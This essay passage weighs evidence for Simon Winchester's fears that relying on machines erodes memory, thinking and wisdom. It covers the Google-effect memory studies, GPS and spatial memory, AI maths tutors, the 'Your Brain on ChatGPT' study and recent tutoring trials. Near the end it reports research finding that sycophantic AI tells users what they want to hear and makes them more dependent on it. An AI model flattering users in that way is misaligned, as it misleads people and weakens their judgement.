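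Cunha (2025), in *A perishable ability?*, extends this worry to a possible future in which people have largely lost the ability to write because machines do it for them. He looks for a precedent in the Greek Dark Ages, from about 1200 to 800 BC. The Mycenaean palaces had kept their accounts in a script called Linear B, which disappeared when the palaces fell. Greeks did without writing until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet about four centuries later.

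The case does show that a whole society can lose the ability to write, but it isn't a very close match. Only a small class of scribes knew Linear B, and they stopped using it because they lost the palaces that employed them, not because they had found an easier tool. More importantly, the Greeks went on composing. The oral poetry behind the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* developed partly during those centuries without writing. People who leave their essays to a language model, by contrast, would have plenty of text but little practice in composing it. Neither the *Phaedrus* nor the Dark Ages offers a precedent for that, so the age of the fear isn't a good reason to dismiss it.

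### Errors, gaps and a missing passage

Provata-Carlone made the most detailed complaints about accuracy, but their quality is mixed. Her main complaint was about how Winchester traced schooling from Mesopotamia to a child's Greek notebook in second-century Egypt. He imagined Roman legionaries carrying the idea of schooling to Britain and Gaul, then teachers following Alexander the Great, and wrote of "intellectual tentacles" spreading west from the Tigris. She objected that this treats Greeks and Romans as mere carriers of a Babylonian idea and ignores what each culture did with what it borrowed.

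She is right about this. In the same passage, Winchester noted that Egypt had schools many hundreds of years before the notebook, so the notebook is no evidence that education came "from afar". He also called the pupils of those early schools the "Cairene nobility", although Cairo is a medieval city. Her charge that the Romans are an anachronism is weaker, because second-century Egypt was a Roman province, though Winchester did wrongly place the legions in Gaul before Alexander.

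Some of her other corrections don't hold up. She faulted Winchester for translating the Greek phrase behind "encyclopaedia" as "general education", which is a standard translation. She disputed his claim that outside influence on early China was "minimal to nonexistent", citing textiles, porcelain figures and column capitals. These show that styles travelled, but Winchester was writing about how formal schooling began. She also wrote that Socrates, on his deathbed, owed a cockerel to Apollo, but in Plato's account he owed it to Asclepius, the god of healing.

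Her list of omissions is more useful. She noted that Winchester wrote at length about attacks on libraries but left out the collection of King Matthias Corvinus of Hungary, which the Turks destroyed in 1526. About 220 of its 2,000 volumes survive because they were already abroad. Her list also includes messengers, postal services, Ada Lovelace and translation, which is the most serious omission in a history of how knowledge travels. The Hong Kong reviewer called religion the "big absent guest" and wanted to know what Winchester made of the Christian link between knowledge and the Fall, or of the decline of inquiry in the medieval Islamic world. But that reviewer admitted that there was "already too much in here".

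According to Ainsworth, Winchester said in at least two interviews that he had written about the racism in a leading mid-century encyclopedia, but that the discussion had to be cut during editing because it might be too controversial or offend too many readers. She thought it would have been valuable, partly because it would have shown that even the most respected reference works can be wrong.

The passage would also have made the book fairer to machines. Wikipedia's false report of a death misled Winchester only overnight, while owners of a printed encyclopedia might have kept its errors about race on their shelves for decades, with what looked like an excellent reason to believe them.

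## Does handing mental work to machines weaken memory and thinking?

People tend to remember less of what they expect a machine to store for them, and students who let a language model solve their practice problems learn less from the practice. The evidence that people then think less in general is much weaker.

Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, usually makes the immediate task easier. Winchester's argument depends on how well people do afterwards without the tool. Some evidence on this already existed for computer files and GPS when his book came out.

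### Memory for saved facts

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner ran four experiments for *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), a paper that other researchers had cited about 1,300 times by late 2020. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer, believing that it would save some and erase others. They later recalled fewer of the statements they thought it had saved than of those they thought it had erased. The researchers also found that people who expected to have access to information later were better at remembering where to find it.

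This result supports the second step of Winchester's argument, that having answers on demand leads people to retain less, but a later attempt to replicate it failed. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times larger on average. They found a significant effect in the original direction in 13 of them, but not in the experiment by Sparrow and colleagues. On average, the effects were about half as large as the originals.

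However, the replication didn't test the memory result. Camerer and colleagues repeated the first experiment to report a significant effect in each paper, and in this paper that experiment tested whether people think of the internet when they don't know an answer. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons, then identified the colour of various words while holding a six-digit number in mind. They were slower with words like "Google" after hard questions, which Sparrow and colleagues took as a sign that the participants were thinking of the internet.

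Camerer and colleagues found no such effect with 234 participants. Sparrow objected that they had changed the number task and that some of the computer words, chosen for an experiment run in 2006, were obsolete. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, repeated the experiment with new words and a number task closer to hers, and analysed results from 89 people. After hard questions, they responded to internet words in 821 milliseconds on average and to other words in 825. The colour-naming effect is probably not real, or is too small to matter, but this is very little evidence about whether people forget what they save.

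The memory result has held up better. *Internet use, users, and cognition* (2023) also reports that people recalled more of the statements they believed had been erased, whether or not the experimenters had told them to remember the statements.

But it may have little to do with computers. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that students remember less of what they think they won't need for an exam. The British Psychological Society pointed out that Sparrow and colleagues hadn't used the internet, and that people might have forgotten just as much after writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend. If so, Winchester was right that people retain less when they have less need to, at least for trivia they have just read in a laboratory. These experiments don't show that people lose what they already know or become worse at remembering things they care about.

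### GPS and the sense of direction

Navigation is a better test of Winchester's fear, because a sense of direction is an ability and not just a set of facts. Several experiments had already found that people who follow a route with GPS learn less about it than people who use a map. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* whether years of GPS use also make people worse at finding their way without it.

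Dahmani and Bohbot estimated the lifetime hours of GPS use of 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, then tested them in virtual mazes. In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and had to learn which one in each pair led to an object. They could learn this by building a mental map, in which the correct path is a little to the right of the pyramids, or by memorising a move, such as going left on seeing the pyramids. Dahmani and Bohbot then paired the paths differently. The objects stayed where they were, so a mental map still worked, but a memorised move could lead down the wrong path.

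Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs. They also noticed fewer landmarks in a second maze and drew poorer maps of it afterwards. The correlations between GPS experience and these results were all between -0.22 and -0.26, where 0 means no relation and -1 a perfect inverse one. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% to 7% of the differences between drivers. Six of the eleven measures showed no significant relation with lifetime GPS use.

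Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some of the tests, with a correlation of -0.68 on the second trial with the new pairs. That is a strong correlation, but the sample is very small and the two rounds of testing don't agree well. In the first round, lifetime GPS use was related to the first trial and hardly at all to the second, while in the follow-up it was the other way round. The map drawings were more consistent, with GPS use associated with poorer maps both times.

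People who are bad at finding their way might use GPS more, so heavy use could be a result of poor navigation rather than its cause. Dahmani and Bohbot argued against this by pointing out that heavy users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. That argument depends on people judging their sense of direction well, and in this sample they didn't. Their ratings had no significant relation to performance in the second maze, and in the first maze the drivers who rated themselves highly did somewhat worse with the new pairs.

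*How is GPS used?* (2024) lists several other studies that connect dependence on GPS with weaker spatial abilities, but these are mostly correlations too. People probably learn less about the places they drive through when they use GPS, but it is less clear that GPS damages their ability to learn a place when they have to.

### Two kinds of maths tutor

Language models can do more of a student's work than a saved file or a GPS receiver can, and researchers have started to measure what students lose. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, some of whom practised maths with one of two GPT-4 tutors. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would answer the question. The other had prompts designed to protect learning, and according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT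 as a study assistant do worse on tests*, it gave hints without giving away the answer.

During practice, students with the ordinary tutor scored 48% better than students without AI, and students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% better. Bastani and colleagues then took the tutors away and tested everyone. Students who had practised with the ordinary tutor now scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the hint-giving tutor largely avoided this loss, but any gain they had on the test was far below 127%.

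Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that she worried about people using such tools "as a crutch" and never building the basic skills. Her experiment is fairly good evidence that this happens in the short run. It also fits Winchester's account of why people would give up mental work, since nobody forced the students to ask for answers. But the students were still learning a skill, so it provides little evidence about an adult who learned algebra twenty years ago and now leaves it to a machine.

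### The brain study

A much more famous experiment bears on the third step of Winchester's argument, that remembering less leads to thinking less. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write short essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. They had 20 minutes for each essay and wrote on questions such as whether we should always think before we speak, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025). All of them wore electrode caps, which detect tiny changes in voltage and show roughly which parts of the brain are active together.

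The ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays, and struggled to quote from them. This isn't very surprising, because people don't usually remember sentences they didn't write.

The fourth session is more relevant to Winchester. Eighteen participants came back and switched, so that people who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their brain connectivity rose, but not to the level of those who had worked unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues called the downside they thought they had found "cognitive debt". The name echoes technical debt, a programmers' term for the extra work that rushing out unfinished code creates later.

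Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raised serious objections in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculated that a study with this design would need about 159 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues ran as many as 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data. At the usual significance threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise would produce about 50 false findings, so the correction for multiple tests matters a lot, but Stanković and colleagues found the explanation of it unclear. Kosmyna and colleagues also report one result from the fourth session in opposite directions in two places, so a reader can't tell which group was better at quoting its essays.

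If relying on a tool builds up cognitive debt, the search engine group should have had some too, but they could quote their essays about as well as the people who had no tools. Another problem is that the eighteen people in the last session were writing about a topic they had already written about, which may engage the brain differently from a new one.

Even if the brain measurements are right, they are hard to interpret. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficiency or overload. She added that the study couldn't show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long run. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann answer "No!" to the question of whether language models make people dumber, and they ask journalists to avoid words like "brain rot". The study is therefore weak support for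 Winchester's third step, and its lead author didn't present it as more than a first look.

### Why the trials disagree

Three trials of AI tutors from 2026 had conflicting results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, and is more than a year of typical progress in Sierra Leone. The strongest students gained the most. The results call for some caution because Google DeepMind was testing its own company's product.

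*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found the opposite at a US university. Across 30 instructors, sections of a course with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy alone, probably because students seldom used the tutor.

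A Stanford review of the research suggests why results vary so much. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers the reviewers found could test cause and effect, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026). In those 52, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

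This makes sense if students learn a method mainly by working through it. A student given a hint still has to take the next step, but one given a finished answer can only copy it. The two Turkish tutors are the best evidence for this explanation, because they used the same model with different prompts. The explanation is more of a guess for the other trials, because Sierra Leone and an American university differ in far more than how students used the tutor, and a maths score isn't the same measure as a final grade. Still, having a teacher in the room would probably affect whether students copied answers.

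If the way people use a tool decides whether it harms them, their unsupervised use matters. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they did worse on later supervised tests of retention. This kind of analysis is worse than an experiment at ruling out the effects of other changes over the same years, but it covers a much longer period than the experiments do, and its results fit what happened in Turkey.

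Experience doesn't seem to fix the problem either. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) reports that students didn't automatically become more responsible users as they advanced through their degrees or got used to AI. It suggests a cycle in which students hand over work, get worse at doing it, and so hand over more. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes this research as a survey of 299 science and engineering students. A survey can't show that the cycle actually happens, but the cycle it suggests is quite close to what Winchester feared.

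### Whether offloading frees the mind

Winchester hoped that people who no longer had to store facts would have more room to think. A related experiment partly supports him. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone's *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015) found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered more of the second.

*The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, a manuscript by Stone and Storm, describes three matching experiments. In the first, 20 students studied a list of ten nouns for 20 seconds. They then either saved the file, knowing that they could look at it again before a test, or closed it without saving. Next they studied a second list, counted backwards in threes for 20 seconds, and tried to recall that list. They remembered 43% of the second list when they had saved the first and 33% when they hadn't. The benefit disappeared when the computer didn't reliably save the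 file, or when the first list was too short to interfere with memory of the second.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, Storm attributes the benefit to people no longer spending mental effort on remembering the saved material. The benefit may extend beyond memory. In *Digital amnesia*, Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which people also did better at arithmetic after saving a word list.

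But Fabrizio and colleagues found little evidence that offloading frees the mind for other tasks. In seven experiments with 892 students in total, they had participants take screenshots of works of art. The students remembered those works less well than ones they had only looked at, and they were no better at arithmetic or at recognising pictures they saw later. Taking screenshots modestly improved their recall of a second set of art, but only under very specific conditions and with lenient marking. Most of the experiments didn't ask students to memorise anything, so taking screenshots may not have saved them any effort. If that is the reason, offloading frees the mind only when a person is struggling to remember something.

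That would be a problem for Winchester's version of the hope. The students in the saving experiment were trying to keep ten words in mind for a minute or so, and letting go of the words freed their attention. Someone who learned the capitals of Europe at school isn't making an effort to remember them while she thinks about something else, so forgetting them wouldn't obviously give her more room to think. She might have saved hours by never learning them, but saving time is different from freeing mental space.

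*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk.

These scientists may have more time to suppose and wonder, and more ideas as a result, but they estimated for themselves how much time they saved, and people aren't always good at that. A longer list of hypotheses doesn't show that the scientists are doing more of the thinking, since a language model can suggest hypotheses too. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved to later stages such as testing and checking. If so, some of the time AI saves may go into sorting through ideas, which is useful but not quite the leisure to dream that Winchester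 had in mind. The scientists also had years of training, so their experience can't show what happens to people who never learn the facts.

### Wisdom

None of these studies measured wisdom or tested people's judgement after years of using AI. The experiments on language models measured test scores, recall and brain activity, and the longest lasted months. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence for or against either the last step of Winchester's argument, that less thought leads to less wisdom, or the hopeful version.

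Research on flattery is a little more relevant to judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear, makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI. This is worrying if, as Winchester thought by the end of his book, wisdom is mostly about how to live. But he feared the effects of handing mental work to machines, and a chatbot that flatters people about a quarrel could worsen their judgement even if they had never handed it any of that work.
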